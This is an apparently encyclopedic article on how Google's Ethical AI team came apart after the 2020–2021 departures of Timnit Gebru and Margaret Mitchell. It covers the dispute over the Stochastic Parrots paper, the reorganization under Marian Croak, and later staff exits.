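# How Google's Ethical AI team unraveled after the Gebru and Mitchell firings

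## The Ethical AI team and Timnit Gebru's exit in December 2020

Google's Ethical AI team consisted of about a dozen researchers who studied the harm that artificial intelligence can do to people and how to prevent it. The team belonged to Google Brain, an AI lab within Google Research, the company's research division. Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images in words, started the team in 2017. Timnit Gebru, a computer vision researcher known for her work on biased face analysis, became its co-leader in 2018. Gebru's employment ended on December 2, 2020, during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google says she resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. Google fired Mitchell the following February, and the two exits set off a long public argument over whether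 a company can employ people to criticize its own technology.

### The team and its place in Google

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016. At Microsoft, she had worked on an app that describes scenes to blind people, and had noticed that a system she was training labeled a light-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, by the Wired journalist Simonite (2021), describes a cautious reception at Google. The company had just published its first paper on fairness in machine learning, after managers held it up for months while they debated whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Mitchell's own first paper there, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, required rounds of meetings with lawyers.

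In 2017, two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked Mitchell to become their manager, and the three of them became the Ethical AI team's first members, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Alex Hanna, who later worked on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell pushed for it, and that Google had not been "feeling particularly magnanimous".

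For her doctorate at Stanford, Gebru had used 22 million cars in Google Street View photos to estimate who lived in a neighborhood. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, showed that commercial services for guessing gender from a face were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. At its first workshop, in December 2017, she met Jeff Dean, then head of Google Brain, and Samy Bengio, a senior researcher there, who both encouraged her to join them. She hesitated because women who had worked at Google Brain told her it was hostile to women and people of color. She told Bloomberg that during negotiations Google also wanted to hire her at a lower level than she thought her experience deserved. Mitchell's offer to share the leadership of the team persuaded her, and she started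 in September 2018.

Two months later the group nearly fell apart because Mitchell was about to quit, Gebru recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020). It recovered and grew to about 12 people. Its leaders had persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. For one such search, they read 300 applications by hand so that recruiters would not screen out certain groups. They spoke to about 20 candidates, interviewed ten and hired two. Gebru and Mitchell both reported to Bengio. By 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, ranked above Bengio, and Dean, who by then ran the whole division, ranked above her.

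The team published research and gave advice but had no authority over products, so its influence depended on persuading people. Even when a product team wanted a safeguard, there were often no engineers to build it, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. Simonite describes three cases in which the team succeeded in persuading others.

In January 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that describe the conditions under which an algorithm works well or is likely to fail. The idea built on Gebru's earlier proposal that AI engineers document their data the way electronics makers document components. Mitchell's team deliberately chose a bland name and offered the method across the company. Google's cloud computing division used the cards to tell the public, for example, how well its face detection performed on different kinds of images.

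Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails, tended to use "he" for an engineer mentioned in a message. A member of the team had a quiet chat with an engineer on the project, more conversations followed, and Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns.

Face recognition cost Google the most of the three. Microsoft and Amazon were selling such services for almost any purpose, including police work. With the Ethical AI team's help, Google launched a version that recognized only public figures and offered it only to vetted media customers, which left potential revenue to its competitors.

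The team often needed agreement from people outside it and didn't get it. Mitchell urged colleagues to call one technology "facial analysis" rather than "facial recognition", because facial recognition is a biometric that governments might soon regulate. She told Bloomberg that her team had to bring in people two levels higher before anyone took the point seriously. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to examine data released by Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, to see whether a pedestrian's skin tone affected detection. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and the meetings went on for months. A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". Gebru told Bloomberg that the team got around such obstacles by publishing papers, which drew outside attention that led to changes within Google.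 Google's control over what its researchers could publish therefore mattered a great deal to the team.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Large language models had become commercially important to Google by 2020. The company had used its own model, BERT, in its search engine since 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 drew a burst of publicity in the summer of 2020. In September, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other groups working on what Google called responsible AI had attended, but nobody had invited theirs. The same month, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together.

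*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveys existing research and reports no new experiments. It begins with energy, citing an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tons a year for the average person. It adds that the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to get a model in their own language. The paper then argues that developers collect so much training text from the web that nobody can document it afterward, so nobody can trace a harm back to its source. It also argues that the amount of text does not make it representative. GPT-2's data, for example, came from links posted on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men, and models pick up the stereotypes of whoever writes most online. Finally, the paper warns that people who read fluent text assume somebody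 meant it, although a language model joins word forms by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". This makes the output useful for deception and easy to trust when it is wrong. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as a project can document, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models.

Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw it after submission told Simonite it was "middle of the road". But it mentioned BERT more than a dozen times.

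Sources differ on how many people wrote the paper. The published version names four: Bender, Gebru, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), list seven, adding Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Five of the seven worked at Google: Gebru, Mitchell and these three men. This matches Dean's statement that Gebru wrote the paper with "four fellow Googlers" and Bloomberg's figure of five Google co-authors. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gave six co-authors, four of them at Google. Both numbers are correct if Gebru is not counted, though the article reads as if it meant the total. Bender's list is the most reliable because she was a lead author and it names each person.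 Three names are missing from the published paper because Google still refused to let its employees appear on it when the final text was due on January 22, 2021.

### From approval to dismissal

Gebru was open about the paper inside Google. In October, according to Simonite, Dean gave her a glowing annual review and suggested that she help other teams develop language software in line with Google's AI principles. She told him about the draft, and he replied that the subject was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department about the paper. Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal review panel, asked for a copy.

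Google researchers need internal approval, known as publication review, before they submit a paper. Vice reported that Gebru entered the draft for review on October 7 and received approval a day later. Bender recalls that approval came before submission, but she gives the deadline for the conference, an annual meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, as October 7, a minor discrepancy of one day. According to VentureBeat, Gebru's colleagues wrote that Bengio and a subject expert had first approved the paper in September, which may have been an earlier, less formal step. Everyone, including Dean, agrees that the paper had approval when it went to the conference. The authors meanwhile sent it to more than 30 people for comment.

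Six weeks later, at about 2 p.m. on Thursday, November 19, a meeting with Kacholia for 4:30 that day appeared in Gebru's calendar. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. Gebru wept. She told MIT Technology Review that public relations and policy staff had previously "watered down" the team's results by objecting to particular wording, and that she had expected something similar this time.

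Gebru never received a copy of the written criticisms. Kacholia gave Bengio a document and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper raised. The document proposed no specific edits. Google later told Simonite that managers had been guarded partly because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

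Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page answer that asked how she might revise the paper. She titled it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know whom she was answering. She sent it to Kacholia on Friday, November 27, and wrote that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Kacholia replied on Monday, asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

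On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable.

The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru had by then spent two years raising complaints about harassment and discrimination in Google Research, and she told the list to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that leaders faced no consequences, citing the organization's hiring of about 14 percent women that year. Bengio had hired 39 percent, she wrote, but had no incentive to do so. Without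 naming the paper, she described the order to retract it as an example of how Google silenced people like her. She ended by advising colleagues to focus on holding leaders accountable and on pressure from outside the company, such as from Congress.

Kacholia replied the next evening, while Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on a road trip. Gebru first heard the news from one of her own staff, who had heard that Gebru had resigned. She then found Kacholia's message in her personal inbox, rejecting her conditions and ending her employment immediately. Her corporate account no longer worked.

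### Dean's two objections

Dean explained the decision to employees in a December 3 email that Platformer also published. He wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision on the paper, and he gave two reasons for it.

His first objection was about timing. He wrote that Google requires two weeks for this kind of review, but the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline and "it was approved for submission and submitted" before reviewers had responded. Gebru's colleagues answered on December 7 in an open letter published by the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change. Vice reported that they had looked at internal data on past reviews and found that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. On those figures, fewer than one paper in ten was approved well before the deadline.

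That is good evidence that Google routinely approved papers late. It is weaker as an answer to Dean's complaint, because the figures show when papers were approved, while the two-week rule concerns when authors submit them for review. A paper submitted two weeks ahead could still be approved on the last day. However, several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the rule evenly at the time. Bloomberg (2021) also reported that Dean admitted in 2021 that the approval process had too many intersecting parts, particularly for "sensitive" research. Whatever the authors did wrong in October, Google's reviewers had had the paper for six weeks when Kacholia called her meeting, three times as long as the rule requires. Lateness can explain why a second review took place after submission, but not why the authors got no chance to revise.

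Dean's other objection was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it left out newer work showing that large models could run far more efficiently, as well as recent methods for reducing their bias. The draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review obtained a copy and found that it did mention efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these did not go far enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

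Google's procedure is harder to defend than its criticism of the paper. Authors who have missed a citation normally add it, and there was time to do so. Gebru's colleagues wrote in a letter quoted by VentureBeat that the authors had received no written feedback and no opportunity to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. The conference accepted the paper on December 22. The dispute was widely known by then, but Bender notes that the primary reviewers had finished before the story broke, so they were judging an anonymous submission. These specialists found that the work met the ordinary standard of the field. We cannot determine whether Dean was right about particular missing papers from their verdict or from the published text, which the authors had weeks to improve.

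Kacholia's alternative, to leave the paper in place and remove the Google employees' names, also fits poorly with a complaint about scholarship, because the same text would have appeared with the same gaps. A company may reasonably keep its name off work it considers weak, but the option suggests that Google's association with the paper troubled its managers at least as much as the bibliography did.

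### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru's email to Kacholia is the crucial document, and the public knows it through similar paraphrases from both sides. Dean wrote that if Google did not meet her demands "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru said she had told Kacholia that she would resign after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns, according to Fortune's (2020) summary of her Bloomberg interview. But in a Twitter post reproduced by Information Age, she wrote "I hadn't resigned" and explained that she had asked for conditions and would respond after her vacation.

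Gebru did threaten to resign, and accounts in which she never raised the possibility are wrong. But her threat depended on Google's answer, and she left the date for later discussion. Even in Dean's version, she still had to "work on" an end date.

Kacholia's reply set Gebru's end date without her. According to Silicon UK, Kacholia wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". An employer who accepts a resignation doesn't need such a reason. Kacholia was citing misconduct, in a different email from the supposed resignation, as grounds for ending the job at once. Dean's account to staff the next day leaves out this reason. He mentions the message to the list only with regret, as one telling people to stop work on diversity programs, and presents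 the departure as Gebru's decision, which Google would "accept and respect".

Her colleagues disputed that she had resigned. Bengio, her direct manager, had not known of any resignation, according to Vice. ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* reported that supporters had called Google's version false in a petition and said that executives had used the list email as a pretext. Members of the team coined the verb "resignated" for what Google had done to her, as Gebru explained to NPR.

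Vice also reported that in California, a worker who announces a resignation for a future date and is then made to leave at once counts as fired. The rule does not fit Gebru's case exactly, since by every account she had not yet named a date, but that hardly helps Google, which treated a conditional, undated offer to leave as a completed resignation. The emails support the reading that Gebru offered to resign and Google then ended her employment on a date it chose, for a reason she had not given. In June 2021, Google still maintained that she had resigned.

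## Margaret Mitchell's firing and the reorganization of early 2021

On December 16, 2020, two weeks after Gebru's exit, the Ethical AI team sent a six-page letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alex Hanna, by then a senior research scientist, sent it on behalf of the whole group. As Eidelson and Bergen reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (2020), the researchers asked Google to:

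- offer Gebru the chance to return at a higher level than before
- have Dean and Kacholia apologize to her
- take Kacholia out of the team's reporting line
- commit publicly to academic integrity
- set up racial literacy training for managers

They also wanted Google to stop describing Gebru's exit as a resignation, which they called "gaslighting", and to not punish anyone who supported her, according to WCLK's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020). Computing's *Google's internal fight over Timnit Gebru case escalates* adds that they asked for more transparency in the review of papers and an investigation of how Google handled complaints about working conditions. The team singled out Kacholia because, it said, she had dismissed Gebru without telling Bengio.

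By the end of March 2021, Google had clearly met one of these demands, because Kacholia no longer oversaw the team. Dean had apologized to staff in general, but not to Gebru. She did not get her job back, and Google still said she had resigned. Pichai had promised to support independent research and Dean had promised clearer rules for approving papers, but they made these promises in internal messages, and the team had asked for a public commitment. When VentureBeat asked in February what Google had done about the demands, a company spokesperson gave no details.

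### Pressure from outside

By late March, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people had signed the open letter supporting Gebru, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*. Over 2,600 of the employees had signed by mid-December, so almost all the later signatures came from outside the company.

On December 17, nine Democratic members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Pichai. The letter raised bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research and Google's lack of diversity, according to a summary in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*. Mitchell had anticipated this kind of trouble. Simonite reports that she had tried to save the Stochastic Parrots paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the case that Google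 could police itself.

The fairness conference that had accepted the paper suspended Google's sponsorship in early March. Google had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run its sponsorships, told VentureBeat (*AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*) that keeping Google as a sponsor for 2021 would not serve the community, and that the organizers would revise their policy for the next year. Gebru had co-founded the conference, but Ekstrand said she took no part in the decision.

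On March 10, Google offered a $60,000 research grant to Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario. He had applied in late 2020 partly because he admired the Ethical AI team, but two days after the offer he turned the money down "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". A Google spokesperson told CNN that the company had given more than 6,500 grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to refuse one. Such protests cost Google very little money, and a single refusal is weak evidence of how most academics felt. Still, Dean conceded in a May interview that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

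### Mitchell's suspension and firing

Mitchell had stayed on as the team's leader and kept criticizing the company in public. On Twitter, she pinned a document that blamed Gebru's firing on racism and sexism at Google. Shortly before her own suspension, she told Google in an email that the firing would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision".

On January 19, 2021, Mitchell lost access to Google's corporate network. The company said its security systems had automatically locked her account after detecting that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts, as Kahn reported in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021).

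People on Mitchell's side described the same activity differently. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had written a script to retrieve notes from her corporate Gmail account about incidents she considered discriminatory. Mitchell gave a similar account in Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021), saying the lockout came after she had used software to scan emails for examples of Google discriminating against Gebru. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other email addresses.

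Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which about 200 employees had founded that month. The union objected to the suspension and to Google's handling of it. Its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) pointed out that Google usually refuses to discuss personnel matters but had publicly accused Mitchell of things the company was still investigating.

Google fired Mitchell on Friday, February 19, after a lockout of 31 days, which many accounts round up to five weeks. Gebru wrote on Twitter that Mitchell got the news in a message to her personal email address, according to The National's *Google fires another AI researcher despite outcry of staff*. Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director who had joined Google the previous September, and a company lawyer told Mitchell's team in a meeting called at short notice. A person familiar with the meeting said they gave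 little explanation.

Google said publicly that a review of Mitchell's conduct had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies", including the removal of confidential business documents and "private data of other employees". The company added that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised such concerns. Hanna accused the company of running a "smear campaign" against both women, and Google declined to comment on the accusation.

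Neither side disputes that Mitchell used software to gather material from her corporate account, or that this led to the lockout. The copying is nearly as well established. Google says it happened, Bloomberg's source described it in terms sympathetic to Mitchell, and Mitchell explained her reasons in a statement that did not deny it.

Google said Mitchell took confidential documents and colleagues' private data, while accounts from her side mention only notes and emails about discrimination. Both descriptions could fit the same files, since a record of discrimination at work will usually contain personal information about colleagues, and an automated search can easily pick up business documents. Google did not publish a list of the files, so outsiders cannot tell how sensitive they were.

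Google and Mitchell also disagree about why she lost her job. If the security system locked her out automatically, as Google says, then managers did not choose when she was suspended, and her script explains the timing better than her tweets do. But people decided to dismiss her, and even if she committed a genuine violation, Google could have punished it more harshly because of who she was. To settle this, we would need to know what happened to other Google employees who copied similar files, which neither side's public statements addressed.

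Two weeks after the firing, a group of Google employees published a letter supporting Mitchell, Gebru and their team. They wanted Congress to strengthen legal protections for whistleblowers in AI research, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*.

### Ten teams under Marian Croak

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put her team under Marian Croak, the vice president who had asked Gebru for a copy of the Stochastic Parrots paper. Croak became head of a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise inside Google Research. Until then she had been in charge of site reliability, the work of keeping Google's services running. She was one of Google's few Black vice presidents and a pioneer of the technology for internet phone calls.

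The new center combined ten teams, with about 100 engineers in total. Besides the Ethical AI team, it included groups working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and engineers who built fairness tools, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). It also covered technology for disabled people. The Ethical AI team, with about a dozen members, became a small part of the center.

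The team now came under Croak, who reported directly to Dean. Kacholia lost responsibility for the researchers, as they had asked. Bengio did too, though the team had not asked Google to remove him. Gebru and Mitchell considered him an ally, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). He resigned in April. Dean, who had publicly defended Gebru's removal, remained in charge.

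Several members of the team learned of the reorganization from the press. Bloomberg reported it first, late on Wednesday, February 17, and Google announced it the next day with a blog post and a six-minute video interview with Croak. VentureBeat noted that the announcement mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell, and Croak talked about self-driving cars and medical diagnosis but not about large language models. On Thursday Hanna wrote on Twitter that there had been "zero accountability for anything that's happened for the past three months".

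Croak said in the video that the field was new and its researchers were in conflict over basic principles: "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" She wanted people to discuss these questions "in a more diplomatic way". The center would examine AI systems that Google was designing or already using, and work with other parts of the company to reduce the harm those systems might do. Croak had already moderated a meeting about the dispute, a few days after Gebru's dismissal, at which Dean and Kacholia faced researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network.

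Gebru said she had admired Croak and confided in her, and found it "incredibly hurtful" to see her "legitimizing what Jeff Dean and his subordinates have done". Other critics questioned Croak's qualifications. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) noted that none of her research had directly addressed AI ethics, and Tech Brew (2021) reported criticism of her earlier patents for surveillance technology.

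Croak's lack of publications on AI ethics was not a serious problem, since Google was hiring a manager for ten teams and not a lead researcher. She had also served on the internal panel that reviewed sensitive uses of the company's technology. A more serious problem was that her diagnosis did not match the team's complaints. She described a field whose members could not agree on what fairness means, but the letter to Pichai concerned how managers had treated Gebru and whether researchers could publish work that went against the company's commercial interests. More diplomatic discussion of fairness would not have resolved either complaint.

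At a staff meeting that Friday, Croak said that answering the researchers' concerns and restoring the company's reputation would take time. She asked employees to hold her "fully responsible" for the attempt. In April the team still had no leaders of its own, though managers had promised to replace Gebru and Mitchell at some point. Hanna told Bloomberg it felt like "a holding pattern".

### The end of Google's review

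Pichai had promised on December 9 to examine the circumstances of Gebru's departure. In a memo quoted by CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase*, he said the review would consider "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes we can put in place". Gebru called the reference to de-escalation "dehumanizing" and said it painted her as an angry Black woman.

Google's legal team carried out the review with outside counsel. On February 19, hours before Mitchell's firing became public, Dean told employees that the review was over. Google declined to disclose the findings, and no published version has come to light. In June, Simonite wrote that it was still unclear who had decided to block the paper or why. A review should have been able to establish these central facts, but the public learned only what measures Google adopted afterward.

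Dean wrote in his memo that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and added, "for that, I am sorry." He also regretted that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company. Bloomberg noted that he did not apologize directly to Gebru. Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* reports that one employee told CNN the memo was "a non-apology". In later internal polling seen by Bloomberg, 62 percent of the people under Dean approved of his performance on diversity and inclusion, down 27 percentage points in a year.

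The memo also said that Google would consider progress on diversity and inclusion when evaluating executives at vice president level and above, and Axios reported that part of their pay would depend on it. Google would at least double the human resources staff working on employee retention, and human resources would review "sensitive" departures. Gebru remarked that Google was now promising some of the things she had apparently lost her job for requesting, without holding anyone accountable. She had a point, at least about executives' incentives. In her message to the women's mailing list, she had complained that leaders had no reason to hire more women, and the new evaluations were meant to give them one.

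Dean promised clearer rules for publication review as well. During 2020 Google had added an extra "sensitive topics" review for papers on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in the company's services. Reuters reported that December that reviewers had asked for changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light.

The researcher Nicholas Carlini described one such case in an email to hundreds of colleagues on February 8. His paper showed that large language models can reveal passages from their training text. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), Carlini wrote that company lawyers had made him and his co-authors replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and delete references to Google's technology and a finding that AI had leaked copyrighted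 material. He called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone and said they had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. That could explain the removal of "breach", which Carlini also listed, but "dangers" is not a legal term, and "risks" is milder without being more accurate.

Executives discussed the problem at the Friday meeting where Croak spoke. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Ghahramani to clarify it. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks early and that Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June. She said most papers would need no extra vetting, and announced that a consulting firm would assess racial equity in the division. Ghahramani told staff that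 Google needed to be "comfortable with that discomfort" when research was critical of the company.

The new rules nevertheless gave lawyers more influence over that kind of research. One of Dean's February memos gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive projects and a prominent part in advising research leaders. A Google source later told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Clearer rules could spare authors a surprise like the one Gebru got in November 2020, but they did not protect a paper from objections by the people whose products it criticized, and they could involve those people earlier.

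Dean also told the AI ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google explained that he expected them to discuss existing remedies, not to invent new ones. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Hanna said she had seen little progress on the promised changes to the review process. She recalled that Croak had encouraged the researchers to continue their work, but that they were getting other signals at the same time.

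## Who left and what became of the group

Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, announced his resignation on April 6, 2021, and set April 28 as his last day. By then he managed only some of the researchers in Google Brain. He did not describe his resignation as a protest. Grant and colleagues, who obtained his farewell email, noted that it did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. He wrote that he was looking forward to his "next challenge".

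### Departures from the team and from the rest of Google

The team lost two more members the following winter. Alex Hanna's last day was February 2, 2022, and Dylan Baker, a software engineer, left at the end of that month. Both joined the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the nonprofit Gebru had founded two months earlier. In *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022), Hanna and Baker criticized the company's leaders but warmly praised their own team. They also said the dismissals had weighed on them and that they wanted to work with Gebru again, according to Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022). A Google spokesperson thanked them for their contributions and said the company was "continuing to expand" its research on responsible AI.

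Nyalleng Moorosi also went from Google to DAIR. She described doing ethical AI work at Google as "a scary time" in a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg called her a former researcher at the company, without naming her team or the date she left. She co-wrote a 2022 paper on documenting health data that Google lists among its responsible AI publications. This connects her to the field but does not establish that she was on the Ethical AI team.

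The two employees CNN named in early 2021 as having resigned over Gebru's treatment both worked outside her team, according to KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*. Engadget, however, wrote that several employees "left the unit" in protest that February. David Baker, an engineering director in trust and safety who had spent more than 16 years at Google, wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, blamed the company's treatment of both Gebru and April Curley, a Black diversity recruiter. Curley said Google retaliated against her for pushing it to hire qualified Black graduates, then fired her. Google disputed her account.

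El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, told Bloomberg that he left in February 2023 because Google refused to engage directly with ethical AI issues. He had helped write a paper arguing that the large models behind AI products cannot, mathematically, be both robust and protective of privacy. He said the company questioned his taking part in the research under Google's name, so he used his academic affiliation instead of defending the work internally. Kacholia had given Gebru a similar choice in 2020, but by his account El-Mhamdi offered to drop the Google affiliation himself.

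| Connection to the Ethical AI team | Name and role | Left Google | Stated reason | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager until February 2021 | Samy Bengio, research manager | April 28, 2021 | His "next challenge" | A competitor |
| Member | Alex Hanna, senior research scientist | February 2, 2022 | Tired of Google's culture; wanted to work with Gebru again | DAIR, director of research |
| Member | Dylan Baker, software engineer | End of February 2022 | Ethical concerns about Google; wanted to work with Gebru again | DAIR, engineer and researcher |
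| Unclear | Nyalleng Moorosi, researcher | By April 2023 | None given | DAIR, senior researcher |
| None: other Google staff | David Baker, director of engineering | January 19, 2021 | Gebru's exit | Not given |
| None: other Google staff | Vinesh Kannan, software engineer | Early 2021 | Treatment of Gebru and Curley | Not given |
| None: other Google staff | El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, research scientist | February 2023 | Google's refusal to engage with ethical AI issues | Not given |

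Only four people, including Gebru and Mitchell, are known to have left the team of about a dozen by the end of February 2022, or at most five if Moorosi was a member and had already left. In her farewell letter, Hanna wrote that she would miss "all of my teammates" and described the team in the present tense.

The three other Google researchers who had worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper stayed for at least a year after Mitchell's firing. A 2022 Google speaker profile lists Ben Hutchinson as a senior researcher in Croak's center, and Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran were listed on the staff of one of the center's teams in April 2023. They evidently did not lose their jobs for helping to write the paper, though Google does not say whether any of them had belonged to the Ethical AI team.

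### The promise to double the staff

In May 2021, Croak said at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase the group's funding. She gave no timetable or funding details. Meredith Whittaker, an organizer of the 2018 employee walkouts at Google, said the company was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

A year after Google promised the doubling, Tech Brew asked about its progress. Google declined to give staff or funding figures, or a deadline for meeting the promise. Croak said in a statement that her teams were continuing to grow. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" and called the plan more "marketing-oriented than actual reality". But she had left nine months after the announcement and, as a researcher on one small team, may not have known how many people the whole organization had hired.

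In March 2022, *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's blog (Jana, 2022), put the staff at "more than 200 people". That figure combines Croak's research center with Jen Gennai's responsible innovation group, which set policy, carried out ethical assessments of Google's work, and employed user researchers, lawyers and human rights specialists. Croak's promise concerned research staff, so the figure doesn't show that Google had kept it early. Unless Gennai's group was very small, the center probably still had fewer than 200 people.

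The center may nevertheless have grown a good deal. Its starting size is uncertain too, because Google moved the accessibility team out of the organization, and a manager there counted five or six original teams, although Bloomberg had reported ten. Google chose not to provide a single figure for the center, which would have answered the question.

Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, argued that the merger had given the work more structure and more visibility among Google's leaders, and made it easier for teams to collaborate and agree on goals. For example, she said the merged teams were building tools to produce Mitchell and Gebru's Model Cards more automatically across the company. This is an advantage, since Mitchell's team had often been unable to find engineers to build what it proposed.

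The center still could not make other parts of Google listen. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, told Tech Brew that divisions such as Search and Ads were "in no way, shape, or form" required to ask it for an ethics review. His colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would make a product better, and when they failed, the product went ahead. Although Google had just put Lemoine on paid leave, he thought the company was "heading in the right direction" and said YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews. Dylan Baker saw little incentive for teams to change a product for ethical reasons, and felt that Google wanted the researchers to stick to research.

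Hanna called Google's publication review process "arbitrary" because a paper's reception could depend heavily on which reviewer the company assigned to it. Google would not say whether it had changed the process since Dean promised clearer rules in February 2021. Clearer rules should make reviewers more consistent, so if Hanna was right, Google had not fixed the problem by the time she left.

### Bloomberg's investigation and the launch of Bard

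OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and were hurrying to add similar technology to the company's most important products. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents for an investigation published in April 2023.

According to Insurance Journal, these workers described the ethics group that Google had promised to strengthen as "disempowered and demoralized". They said the company had told staff responsible for the safety of new products not to get in the way of generative AI tools. One former employee who had asked to work on fairness in machine learning said managers objected that it interfered with "real work", and that this eventually affected the employee's performance review. More than a dozen of the workers saw the removal of Gebru and Mitchell as a turning point.

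Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary. Reviews were mandatory only for research papers and for Google Cloud's products and customer deals. Research on delicate subjects such as biometrics or children also had to pass a sensitive topics review by Gennai's group.

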